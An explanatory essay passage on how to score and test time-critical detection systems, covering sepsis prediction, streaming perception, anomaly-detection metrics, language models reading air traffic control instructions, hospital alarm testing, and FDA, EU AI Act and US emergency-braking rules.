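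| Time of the prediction | "Sepsis" | "No sepsis" |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 |
| 9 hours before | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 hours before | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 |

Later hours don't count. For a patient who never develops sepsis, each hour with a false alarm scores −0.05 and each hour without an alarm scores 0. The organisers added up the scores for every hour and every patient, then rescaled the total so that a program that never predicted sepsis got 0 and the best possible program got 1.

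Because each hour adds to or subtracts from the score, a program has to keep repeating its alarm. Suppose a program predicts sepsis once, six hours before onset, and then goes silent because a nurse has already come. It earns 1 point for that hour and loses 10 over the next nine hours, for a total of −9. Constant silence would score −10 and perfect predictions 7.5, so on the rescaled range the program gets only 0.06 for this patient. A program that starts its alarm at onset and keeps it on for the remaining hours gets 0.42. This scoring suits a risk display that stays lit, but it can rank programs wrongly if staff respond to the first alarm.

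The competition also showed how much the choice of score matters. The organisers gave the teams training data from two hospital systems and kept data from a third hidden. Reyna and colleagues measured how closely the ranking by this score matched the ranking by AUROC, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were 0.79 and 0.84 at the two familiar systems, but only 0.05 at the hidden one.

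The programs' AUROC rankings at the hidden system were nearly the same as at the other two, but their rankings by the competition's score were almost unrelated. This is probably because the programs could still tell sicker patients from healthier ones, but their alarm thresholds didn't suit the new hospital. AUROC ignores the threshold, so a hospital that relied on it would have missed this problem.

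### Comparing the answer with the world as it is now

A car's vision system has to report continuously where everything around the car is. By the time it has analysed an image, the objects have moved. If the analysis takes 200 milliseconds, another car travelling at 50 km/h is nearly three metres from where the image showed it.

An ordinary test ignores this delay, because it compares the system's output with the image the system analysed. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed *streaming accuracy* instead. At every video frame, the test compares the system's latest finished output with the objects' true positions at that moment. If no new output is ready, the old one counts again. Slow and inaccurate systems both lose points, so the test needs no separate penalty for delay.

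Li and colleagues tried this on city driving videos. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the boxes a system draws match the real objects. It fell from 38.0 in the ordinary test to 6.2 in the streaming test. Tracking objects, predicting their movement and choosing which frames to analyse raised it to 17.8. Simulating unlimited computers raised it only to 20.3, because each frame still takes time to analyse even if the system never has to wait for a free processor.

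They also found that a system can sometimes do better by waiting briefly for a newer frame. Suppose that frames arrive every 33 milliseconds and each takes 60 to analyse. The system finishes its first frame at 60 milliseconds. If it then starts on the frame from 33 milliseconds, its answer comes at 120 and is 87 milliseconds out of date. If it waits for the frame at 67 milliseconds, its answer comes at 127 but is only 60 milliseconds out of date.

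A fast enough detector avoids most of these complications. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) points out that if a detector finishes each frame before the next arrives, it skips none and its delay is small and constant. Engineers can then train the model to predict where objects will be one frame later. Li and colleagues note that a test could also require positions slightly further ahead, to allow for the time the car needs to plan its response.

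Tests of general-purpose models on live video are even more lenient. *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026) measures how promptly models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash notice events. While an event is visible, the researchers question the model about every second of video, showing it the preceding minute each time, and stop at its first correct answer. This shows how much of an event a model has to see before recognising it. The test doesn't count false alarms at other times. The model also doesn't have to decide when to respond, because running these models afresh on every frame would cost too much.

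### How random guesses came to look excellent

For years, most research on anomaly detection used *point adjustment*, a scoring rule that ignores delay. If a detector flags even one moment of an anomaly, every moment of that anomaly counts as detected. The reasoning was sensible, since one alert is enough to make an operator look, but the rule gives the same credit for flagging the last moment of an anomaly as for flagging the first.

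Point adjustment also rewards guessing. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) proved that random scores can reach an F1 close to 1 after point adjustment if the anomalies are long. Suppose a recording has 10,000 moments, including one anomaly that lasts 500, and a program flags 1 percent of moments at random. The program has a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.99^500) of flagging at least one moment of the anomaly.

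| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous moments detected | 5 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Moments flagged falsely | 95 | 95 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The adjustment multiplies correct detections by 100 but leaves false alarms unchanged. This was a practical problem because anomalies in the usual test data lasted between 100 and 5,000 moments. Kim and colleagues found that random scores beat most of the leading methods under the adjustment. Even without it, those methods did little better than an untrained neural network. Much of the reported progress may therefore have come from the scoring rule.

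Kim and colleagues suggested applying the adjustment only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of the anomaly. This makes guessing harder, but it can penalise a detector that raises one prompt alarm and then stops. Other repairs address delay directly. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version that counts an anomaly as detected only if the detector flags it within the first *k* time steps. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) uses a similar limit and also counts each anomaly once, regardless of length, so that credit for one long anomaly can't offset several false alarms. Recall is the same as timely sensitivity if each anomaly counts once and *k* matches the time after which action no longer helps. If recall counts time steps instead, long anomalies affect it more than short ones. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) replaces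 the fixed limit with credit that falls gradually as the delay grows.

The leading current benchmark, TSB-AD, uses *VUS-PR* as its main score rather than any of these. Researchers have followed it, and *PaAno* (2026), for example, ranks detection methods by VUS-PR. The metric starts from a curve of precision against recall at every possible threshold. It gives partial credit for alarms within a margin just before or after an anomaly, and averages the area under the curve over several margin widths.

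*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random guesses could also fool the newer scores. Lyu ran up to 41 random or otherwise uninformed detectors on each of 250 recordings, and counted a score as fooled if the best of these attempts reached at least 90 percent of the best result from six real detectors.

| Score | Fooled by one attempt | Fooled by the best of 10 | Fooled by the best of 41 |
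|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1, based on how near alarms are to anomalies | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC, the same idea as VUS-PR but with the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The later columns matter because researchers sometimes run a program many times and report only the best run. VUS-PR is hard to inflate this way because the anomalies were rare, typically covering 0.34 percent of a recording. About 0.34 percent of whatever a random program flags will be anomalous, so its precision stays tiny. The area under a ROC curve varies much more by luck when there is only one anomaly to find. According to *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), a wider margin can still raise VUS-PR because more random alarms fall inside it. The remedy is to subtract the score a random detector would get and rescale the rest.

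The field has largely stopped rewarding random guesses, but it hasn't solved the problem of late detection. VUS-PR gives as much credit for flagging the end of an anomaly as for flagging its beginning, so a detector could lead the TSB-AD ranking and still flag anomalies too late for anyone to act.

### Counting errors by how dangerous they are

A harmless error and a deadly one can also lower a score by the same amount. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is heading towards a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and nine parked cars stand further away. A detector finds 90 percent of the objects whether it misses the pedestrian or one of the parked cars.

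One remedy is to weight each object by its *time to collision*, which is its distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Suppose the weight is 1 divided by this time. The pedestrian, who is two seconds away, has a weight of 0.5. If each of the nine parked cars is 20 seconds away, each has a weight of 0.05, and the total is 0.95. Missing one parked car then lowers the score only to 95 percent, but missing the pedestrian lowers it to 47 percent.

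This simple version assumes that everything keeps moving as it is now. A child standing on the kerb is not on a collision course, so she would get no weight until she stepped into the road, when it may be too late to brake.

Another approach measures how much an error changes what the car would do. Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed a score of this kind in 2020. They run the car's planning software twice, once with the detector's output and once with the true objects, and compare the probabilities that it gives to different paths. The measure of difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If *p* is the probability of an action given the true objects and *q* its probability given the detected ones, then

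divergence = Σ p × ln(p/q), summed over all the actions.

Suppose that the planner can only brake or continue, and would brake with 95 percent probability if the detector reported the pedestrian. If the detector misses her and the probability drops to 5 percent, the divergence is 2.65. If the detector misses a parked car and the probability drops only to 94 percent, the divergence is about 0.001. The score can also count a missed child on the kerb, if the planner would slow down for her. This depends on a good planner, because if the planner doesn't respond to children on kerbs, missing one doesn't affect the score.

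### Air traffic control

The same distinction between harmless and dangerous errors matters for language models. The preprint *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests it on air traffic controllers' instructions to pilots. If "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" is shortened to "climb to flight level 350", most of the words remain, but a pilot who follows the shortened instruction may climb too early.

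Eight language models had to extract the action and its details from 500 real air traffic control instructions. To weight the details, Chang and colleagues asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious an error in each kind would be. An aircraft's call sign, altitude and runway each got a weight of 1, a condition such as "after RIVER" got 0.5, and the name of the controller's station got 0.2.

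A weighted average still lets many correct details make up for one dangerous mistake. Chang and colleagues therefore also used a geometric average. Let *w* be the weight of a detail, and let *m* be 1 if the model got the detail right and 0 if it didn't. Then

score = exp( Σ w × ln(m + 0.00001) / Σ w ).

If the wrong details have a share *x* of the total weight, the score is very close to 10^(−5x). The paper gives two examples:

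| Error | Weighted average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| "Singapore tower" instead of "Singapore ground" | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Flight level 250 instead of 240 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

GPT-5.4, the best model without examples or extra training, had an ordinary F1 of 0.74 and a geometric score of 0.54. Chang and colleagues conclude from such gaps that ordinary scores make the models look more reliable than they are. The size of the gap is weak evidence for this, because it depends on the constant 0.00001 in the formula. With a constant of 0.001, the altitude error would score about 0.11 rather than 0.02. The main rankings, however, stayed the same when Chang and colleagues varied the constant.

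The same results include better evidence. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.74 but got every action and required detail right in only 44 percent of the instructions. Controllers also rated how acceptable 200 of the models' outputs were, and their ratings correlated more strongly with the geometric score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

In a second test, the models checked *readbacks*, in which a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. Of 1,000 artificial readbacks, 700 contained an error. The models rated the danger, and Chang and colleagues counted how often they rated it too low (under-triage). GPT-4o mini underrated the danger in 459 cases and Qwen-Plus in 49, although the two had almost the same geometric score in the first test. The paper reports these as 46 and 5 percent of all readbacks. But a model can't underrate the danger of a correct readback, so the rates among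 the 700 with errors, 66 and 7 percent, are more informative.

A low rate of under-triage is not enough by itself, because a controller would soon learn to ignore a model that is often wrong. Among the six models that worked without added rules, examples or training, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate, with 31 cases, but it chose the right level of danger only 24 percent of the time. It judged whether readbacks were correct with 71 percent accuracy, one point higher than if it had labelled every readback incorrect.

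Two other studies found that fluent or mostly correct text can hide operational mistakes. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), an earlier, smaller study from the same group, found errors concentrated in details such as runway names, even when the models identified the action correctly. The models gave far fewer fully correct answers when they worked from speech-recognition output. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models played the controller. Showing them a sample transcript made eight of them sound more like real controllers but did not improve their decisions.

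Chang and colleagues' scores measure danger but not delay, so a correct answer earns the same credit however long it takes. The study lists response times separately, typically two to three seconds for GPT-5.4. The models tested are not the newest, so the results are more useful for deciding how to score such systems than for judging how well the best ones now perform.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

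Lavin and Ahmad admit that two of the three sets of weights in their benchmark are "somewhat arbitrary". The 12, six and three hours used in the sepsis competition are somewhat arbitrary too. But a score without explicit weights still has implicit ones. F1 counts a miss and a false alarm equally, which hardly any hospital would choose deliberately.

People often don't need to agree on exact weights to choose between two systems. Suppose one monitor detects eight of ten bleeds in time and raises 20 false alarms, while another detects six and raises two. The first prevents two more cases of shock but raises 18 more false alarms, so it is better if preventing one case of shock matters more than avoiding nine false alarms. A hospital that considers one case of shock as bad as somewhere between 20 and 100 false alarms can choose the first monitor without settling on a number. It should use the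 same ratio to set its alarm threshold as it uses to compare monitors.

Even weights set by experts can be wrong in individual cases. A missing "after RIVER" is harmless if no other aircraft is nearby but could be fatal if one is crossing above. The controllers' weight of 0.5 is an average over such situations. A score that accounted for the surrounding traffic would be more accurate, but someone would have to record that traffic for every instruction.

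### Tuning to the score

Developers who know how a score works can raise it without helping anyone. Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, trained their program directly on the sepsis competition's score and came sixth. They then checked when its first alarm would have sounded for each patient in a sample not used in training. At the threshold with the best score, the program raised a false alarm for 45 percent of patients without sepsis. When it detected sepsis, the first alarm typically came 27 hours before onset, earlier than the competition's limit of 12 hours.

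The weights explain this. The penalty for a wrong prediction at onset is 33 times the penalty for one more than 12 hours before. An alarm that sounds 27 hours before onset and stays on loses only 0.75 points for its 15 premature hours, less than the program can gain in the hour that falls six hours before onset. But staff would see a program that raises alarms for nearly half of healthy patients and a day too early for those who become ill.

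Developers tune to every score, including F1, and tuning is useful if the score measures the right thing. Chang and colleagues trained one model with all words weighted equally and again with more weight on the dangerous details. The added weight raised the share of fully correct answers from 40 to 58 percent, and also raised F1. The sepsis score was flawed because it rated each hour separately, while a nurse responds mainly to the first alarm. Scoring the first alarm and also reporting the share of patients with a false alarm would have exposed the problem.

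Competition rules can limit other kinds of tuning. PhysioNet allowed each team ten scored entries in the official phase, ran each team's final choice only once on the full hidden data, and disqualified teams that had secretly worked together to get more attempts. Researchers who publish outside competitions face no such limits, so Lyu recommends that they report a single run or say how many runs they tried.

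### Ten events are too few

Emergencies are rare, so even a large test may contain only a few. Suppose a monitor detects all ten bleeds in a trial. If its true miss rate is *q*, the chance of this is (1 − q)^10. That chance falls to 5 percent when *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. So a monitor that misses a quarter of all bleeds could still detect all ten in the trial.

| Events, none of them missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
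|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For 30 or more events, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of events. To show that a system misses fewer than one event in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 events without a miss. The same limits apply to late alarms if the tester counts them as misses.

Weighting widens the margin of error, because a few events then account for most of the score. Statisticians estimate the effective number of events as (Σw)² / Σw². If one of ten events has a weight of 9 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective number is 324/90, or 3.6. A danger-weighted score from ten events can therefore be less certain than an unweighted score from four.

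This is a good reason to report the margin of error, but not to go back to scores that ignore time, because those scores come from the same ten events and measure misses with just as much uncertainty. A small trial can still reveal a large difference. If two monitors were equally prompt and each faced ten separate bleeds, a gap at least as wide as eight timely alarms to two would occur only about 2 percent of the time. A gap of eight to six would give the hospital almost no evidence that one monitor was more prompt than the other.

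Testers can learn more from a small number of events by recording how many minutes of notice each alarm gave, not just whether it came in time. They can also pool events from several hospitals, as long as they also report each hospital's results separately. In the sepsis competition, pooled results alone would have hidden how differently the programs ranked at the third hospital system.

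## Testing the whole system and what the rules require

Timely sensitivity measures how often a monitor raises an alarm early enough. But a prompt alarm can still fail if the paging network is slow or the nurse is busy with another patient. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that AI safety depends on whether people can still notice, challenge, contain and correct errors once a system is part of ordinary work. Their paper offers a framework rather than new measurements. A hospital could apply the idea to the invented ward monitor in eight steps:

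| Step | Error it can expose | Error it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the decision window | A deadline too generous for the night staff | A bleed that the model misses |
| 2. List the errors that matter | A dangerous error that no planned test covers | An error that nobody thinks of |
| 3. Replay past records in time order | Misses, false alarms and late alarms by the model | A failure of the live sensors or pagers |
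| 4. Delay and drop inputs | "Stable" on the screen after a sensor has come off | A fault that nobody simulates |
| 5. Simulate many alarms at once | Alarms that wait too long in a queue | A misreading of one patient's data |
| 6. Test staff with correct and misleading outputs | Staff who follow a wrong output or ignore a right one | Alarm fatigue that builds up over months |
| 7. Run the monitor silently beside current practice | Correct alarms that tell staff nothing new | Staff who trust the monitor too much |
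| 8. After launch, check cases in which it stayed silent | Misses that nobody reported | False alarms |

### Steps 1 to 3: the window, the errors and the replay

The hospital first runs drills on day and night shifts to measure how long staff take to start treatment after an alarm. It should set the deadline for alarms by the slow responses, not the typical one. If half of the responses take more than 15 minutes and one in ten takes more than 25, an alarm 15 minutes before the shock comes too late half the time, and an alarm 25 minutes before it still comes too late one time in ten.

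The staff then use a hazard analysis such as STPA to list the errors that could harm patients, and write down how many of each they will accept. Doing this before they see any results makes it harder to excuse a bad result later.

In the replay, the monitor has to receive each reading when it would have arrived on the ward. Suppose a nurse took a blood sample at 02:00 and the laboratory returned the result at 02:40, but the result is filed in the record under 02:00. A replay that uses the filed time gives the monitor the result 40 minutes early, and the monitor raises an alarm at 02:01. On the ward, the same alarm would have come at 02:41, eleven minutes after the window closed, so the replay wrongly counts a late detection as timely.

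Replay can also make a good alarm look false. If a surgeon stopped a bleed at 02:15, before it caused shock, a tester who looks only for shock in the record will count an alarm at 02:10 as false. Someone therefore has to read the notes of patients who received early treatment.

### Steps 4 to 6: faults, surges and staff

The hospital then repeats the replay with damaged data. Suppose the monitor typically needs 18 minutes of readings to detect a bleed. If every reading arrives five minutes late, the typical alarm still comes seven minutes before the window closes. If every reading arrives 15 minutes late, the alarm comes three minutes after it closes. Testers should also freeze a reading at its last value, because a frozen blood pressure looks normal and can be more dangerous than a missing one. The monitor passes if it reports that it is no longer receiving live readings from the patient.

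When many alarms come at once, some patients may be treated too late even if the monitor works perfectly. For example, a monitor might raise six alarms at 02:10, all for bleeding patients who will go into shock at 02:45. Two nurses are on duty, and each needs 15 minutes with a patient before treatment can start. They start treating two patients at 02:25, two more at 02:40 and the last two at 02:55, ten minutes into the shock. A test of the monitor alone would count six timely detections. Six bleeds at once are very unlikely, but four false alarms and two real ones would do the same harm if the nurses answered the false ones first.

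In the staff test, nurses work through simulated cases without knowing which of the monitor's outputs are wrong, as in the Ohio State experiment. Testers record how often the nurses correct a wrong output, how often they overrule a right one, and how long they take. If half of the simulated alarms are real, but only one in ten is real on the ward, nurses will probably respond faster in the test than they would at work. A realistic mix of real and false alarms needs many more cases, which is expensive.

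### Steps 7 and 8: silent runs and silent cases

During a silent run, testers record when the monitor would have raised an alarm and when staff noticed the problem on their own. They also learn how many alarms to expect each night. They can't measure the miss rate precisely in a short time. If the ward has one bleed a fortnight, six months will produce only 13. Even if the monitor detects all 13 in time, its true rate of missed or late detections could be as high as 21 percent. Running it on ten such wards at once would provide about 130 bleeds in the same period.

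After launch, staff see every false alarm, but somebody has to look for the misses. Reviewing stays without an alarm purely at random is inefficient. If one in 1,000 of these stays includes a missed bleed, a random sample of 300 will contain none about 74 percent of the time. It is better to review more of the stays in which a miss is likely, plus a random sample of the rest. The reviewers shouldn't see the monitor's scores, which could influence their judgement.

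Here is an invented example with 10,000 silent stays:

| Group | Stays | Reviewed | Missed bleeds found | Estimated missed bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency transfusion or unplanned transfer to intensive care | 50 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Score just below the alarm threshold | 950 | 190 | 2 | 10 |
| All others | 9,000 | 300 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 90 |

If the monitor detected 84 of the 100 known bleeds in the same period, its estimated sensitivity is 84 percent. But finding no misses in a sample of 300 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 1 percent, or 90 more misses among the other 9,000 stays. In that case, the sensitivity would be only 44 percent. Most of those extra misses would be bleeds that stopped by themselves or that staff noticed in time, since the patients needed no emergency care. The hospital should still report the range, because similar bleeds may not end as well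 in the future.

### Four operational measures

Once the monitor is in use, the hospital can track four quantities that a test of the model alone would leave out.

*End-to-end delay* is the time from the patient's first abnormal reading to the moment a nurse receives the alarm. The average hides the dangerous delays, so the hospital should report the delay that the slowest 5 percent and 1 percent of alarms exceed. It also has to measure the whole path. Suppose an alarm passes through a sensor, a network, the model, a paging service and a phone, and each independently stalls 1 percent of the time. About 5 percent of alarms will then stall somewhere, although each supplier can truthfully report that its part is prompt 99 percent of the time. The devices' clocks must also agree, or the measured delay will be wrong.

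The *share of deadlines missed* is the proportion of real events for which help could not have come in time. The hospital should count late alarms and misses separately, since they can need different fixes.

*Alarms per person per hour* measures the workload of the people who respond. A 20-patient ward with a false alarm every 50 minutes has 1.2 false alarms an hour, which is 0.6 per nurse when two are on duty and 1.2 when one works alone at night. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to handle, the night nurse spends 18 minutes of every hour on false alarms.

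*Time to retract a false alarm* should be measured until the last person acting on the alarm learns that it was false. At Kenwood High School, the software's log recorded a retraction after two minutes, but the police did not learn that the alarm was false until more than 19 minutes had passed.

### American rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. A law passed in 2016 exempts some software that helps doctors and nurses make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

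1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations and does not direct them.
4. It lets them check the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA does not accept that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" meets the fourth criterion, because staff are unlikely to have time to check. The agency argues that urgency also increases automation bias for the same reason.

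*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a briefing FDA officials gave in March, includes examples of software that counts as a device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device, and so is software that analyses hourly heart-rate and blood-oxygen readings and alerts staff when a patient gets worse. The ward monitor would therefore almost certainly be a device, and FDA may have to review it before sale.

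The previous guidance, from 2022, dealt with time-critical decisions under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the agency's overall approach has not changed. Moving these decisions to the fourth criterion still has a practical effect. FDA now chooses not to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Time-critical software fails the fourth criterion, so it does not qualify.

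As Covington points out, FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. One of its examples of a device is a program that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours. But FDA officials added that not every warning of harm within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. FDA could base a definition on lead time. If a nurse needs 10 minutes to check the reasons for an alert and 15 to respond, an alert with less than 25 minutes' lead time would be time-critical. Without a definition, developers have an incentive to sell a risk score without an alarm and leave hospitals to use the score as an alarm.

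The guidance sets no maximum delay, minimum sensitivity or maximum number of false alarms, and is not legally binding. FDA uses it to decide which software to oversee. A program built on a language model can qualify for the exemption if professionals can check the basis of its advice. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly, although other FDA policies may spare it from enforcement.

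### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses. One entry covers AI systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, decide who gets that help first, or triage patients in emergency care. The model that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen would probably fall under this entry.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life and to test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must state its accuracy in the instructions, build it to keep logs, and design it so people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. But the Act sets no common limit on late, missed or false alarms, because each provider chooses thresholds to suit the system's purpose.

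These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include emergency calls and triage. The date is now 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### The US braking rule

American road-safety law comes much closer to setting a numerical limit. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, reproduced in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to cars and light trucks, whether or not their software uses machine learning. In track tests, a car has to warn the driver and then brake without touching the vehicle or mannequin ahead.

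The rule does not state a maximum reaction time, but the ban on contact implies one. A car travelling at 80 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 31 metres to stop, so it has to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would hit a stationary car. The hardest case is probably a child-sized mannequin that walks out from behind parked vehicles in front of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h. From the distances in the rule, the mannequin comes into view roughly 1.6 seconds before the car would hit it. The car has to start braking about 0.9 seconds before that point to stop in time, which leaves about 0.7 seconds to decide.

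Two tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, which is harmless but can reflect radar. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

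These tests limit false braking in two situations but don't measure how often it happens on the road. A car that brakes for nothing once in 1,000 trips would very likely pass. The tests take place on a straight, dry road with no bridges or signs overhead, but Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truckers have complained of false braking caused by the shadows of overpasses and by guardrails on curves. Mild false braking may also stay within the limit. In the gentlest of the typical Tesla cases that NHTSA described, the car loses 10 miles per hour over three seconds, an average deceleration of only 0.15 g.

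The rule also requires the car to check continuously for malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and to show the driver a warning light if it can no longer meet the standard. This is like a ward monitor reporting a loose sensor instead of displaying "stable".

Manufacturers have to comply from 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. The change is not final, despite headlines such as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. NHTSA's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

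Carmakers want to change the rule itself. Their trade association challenged it in court in January 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule. The association argues that requiring cars to avoid collisions at up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) is unrealistic and that the rule will make cars brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters article.

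The worry about erratic braking has a physical basis. A driver who swerves at 5 m/s² needs about 0.9 seconds to move two metres sideways, at any speed. At 80 km/h, the car has to start braking 1.4 seconds before impact, half a second before an attentive driver would have to swerve. Some of that braking will be unnecessary because the driver would have steered around the obstacle. But the association's figure of 62 miles per hour needs qualifying, because in the tests above 80 km/h the driver also brakes and the automatic system only has to add enough braking to avoid contact.

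NHTSA earlier estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. Unneeded braking could cause some crashes and reduce that benefit. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the agency is open to data on whether unexpected braking is a significant danger.

### Standards for alarms and cars

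ISA-18.2 is a voluntary standard for managing alarms in refineries, chemical plants and similar sites, where most alarms come from conventional automation. It defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. Before adding one, engineers have to record what could go wrong, what the operator should do and how much time the operator has. An alarm fails this review if nobody can act on it in time. If Baltimore County had applied the same rule to its gun alerts, it would have had little reason to send them to administrators who had no decision to make.

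The standard also recommends, but does not require, targets that count real and false alarms together. About six alarms an hour per operator is likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an *alarm flood*, and floods should take up less than about 1 percent of the time. These targets suit control rooms better than hospitals. If each alarm took 15 minutes to handle, a nurse who received six an hour would need 90 minutes of work for every hour on duty.

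ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, as in the Tempe and Cruise crashes. Manufacturers following the standard look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a pedestrian whose classification keeps changing, and try to reduce both the hazardous situations they know about and those they have not yet discovered. They set their own target for acceptable risk and gather evidence that the car meets it. The standard sets no general limit on late braking, misses or false alarms.

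### Limits or procedures?

| Rule or standard | Lateness | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| EU AI Act | Provider sets thresholds | Provider sets thresholds | Provider sets thresholds |
| US braking rule | No contact in track tests | No contact in track tests | Less than 0.25 g of added braking in two tests |
| ISA-18.2 | Operator must have time to respond | No limit | Suggested limit on all alarms together |
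| ISO 21448 | Manufacturer sets targets | Manufacturer sets targets | Manufacturer sets targets |

Only the US braking rule sets binding numerical limits. Fixed limits let buyers compare products and prevent manufacturers from explaining away a failed test. They can also force improvements that manufacturers don't make voluntarily. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to make emergency braking standard, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95 percent of its vehicles, according to Boursorama. But NHTSA now doubts that manufacturers can meet the rule's limits by 2029, so making the brakes work at night and at high speed is evidently much harder than fitting them.

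A fixed limit covers only the situations included in the test. If the test uses steel plates but not shadows, engineers can tune a car to ignore the plates while it still brakes for shadows. A single limit would also work poorly in hospitals, where the time available to act varies so much. An alarm five minutes after the first sign would be excellent for an infection that develops over hours but useless for a cardiac arrest.

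Requiring a procedure avoids this problem, since each hospital or manufacturer can set limits that fit its own patients or roads. A procedure can also cover risks that no standard test includes, such as a surge of requests during a power cut. But a company can complete every step and still accept a poor result. To object, an outsider has to show that the company's threshold was unreasonable, which is harder than pointing to a failed test.

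Regulators could combine the two by requiring each hospital to set a limit on late and missed alarms for its own wards, publish it, and report how often the monitor exceeds it. The rule would have to require checks of cases where no alarm sounded, because a hospital that never looks for missed alarms will report very few.
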